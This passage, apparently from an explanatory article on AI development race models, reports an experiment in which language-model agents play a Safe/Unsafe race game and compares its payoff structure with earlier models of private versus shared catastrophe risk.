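Pham and colleagues had AI agents based on seven language models play the game and extended it to groups of up to five. They first tested the agents' understanding with questions about the rules, the current state of the race and the payoffs. Agents that could repeat the rules accurately were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change their choices.

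AI models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond differently to their rivals or to their position in the race. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed between models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, as in Gan's main model, or safer, as in Polborn's. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested, and don't treat the agents as substitutes for human participants.

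### A private risk instead of a shared one

In both experiments, a player's Unsafe choices can destroy only that player's payoff, whereas in a hazard-rate race one developer's catastrophe harms everyone. A player who finishes behind keeps its earnings from each round, however many risks either player took. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the game in which, again, only the risk-takers lose their gains in a disaster.

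In that model, players tend to choose Unsafe development when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though Safe development would be better for everyone. Above 78%, they tend to choose Safe without any regulation. These limits assume that Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and that the prize matters much more than the profits along the way. The experiment's maximum risks of 60% and 90% fall on different sides of the 78% limit, yet participants behaved similarly at both. The comparison is only approximate, because in the experiment the prize was smaller relative to the profits from each round and participants could mix the two kinds of development.

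The experiments therefore test how people respond to competition for a prize, not to the hazard externality. In a version with a shared hazard, one player's Unsafe choices could wipe out both players' payoffs. Some participants might then choose Unsafe less often to avoid harming their rival, while others might take less care because their rival could wipe out their payoff anyway.
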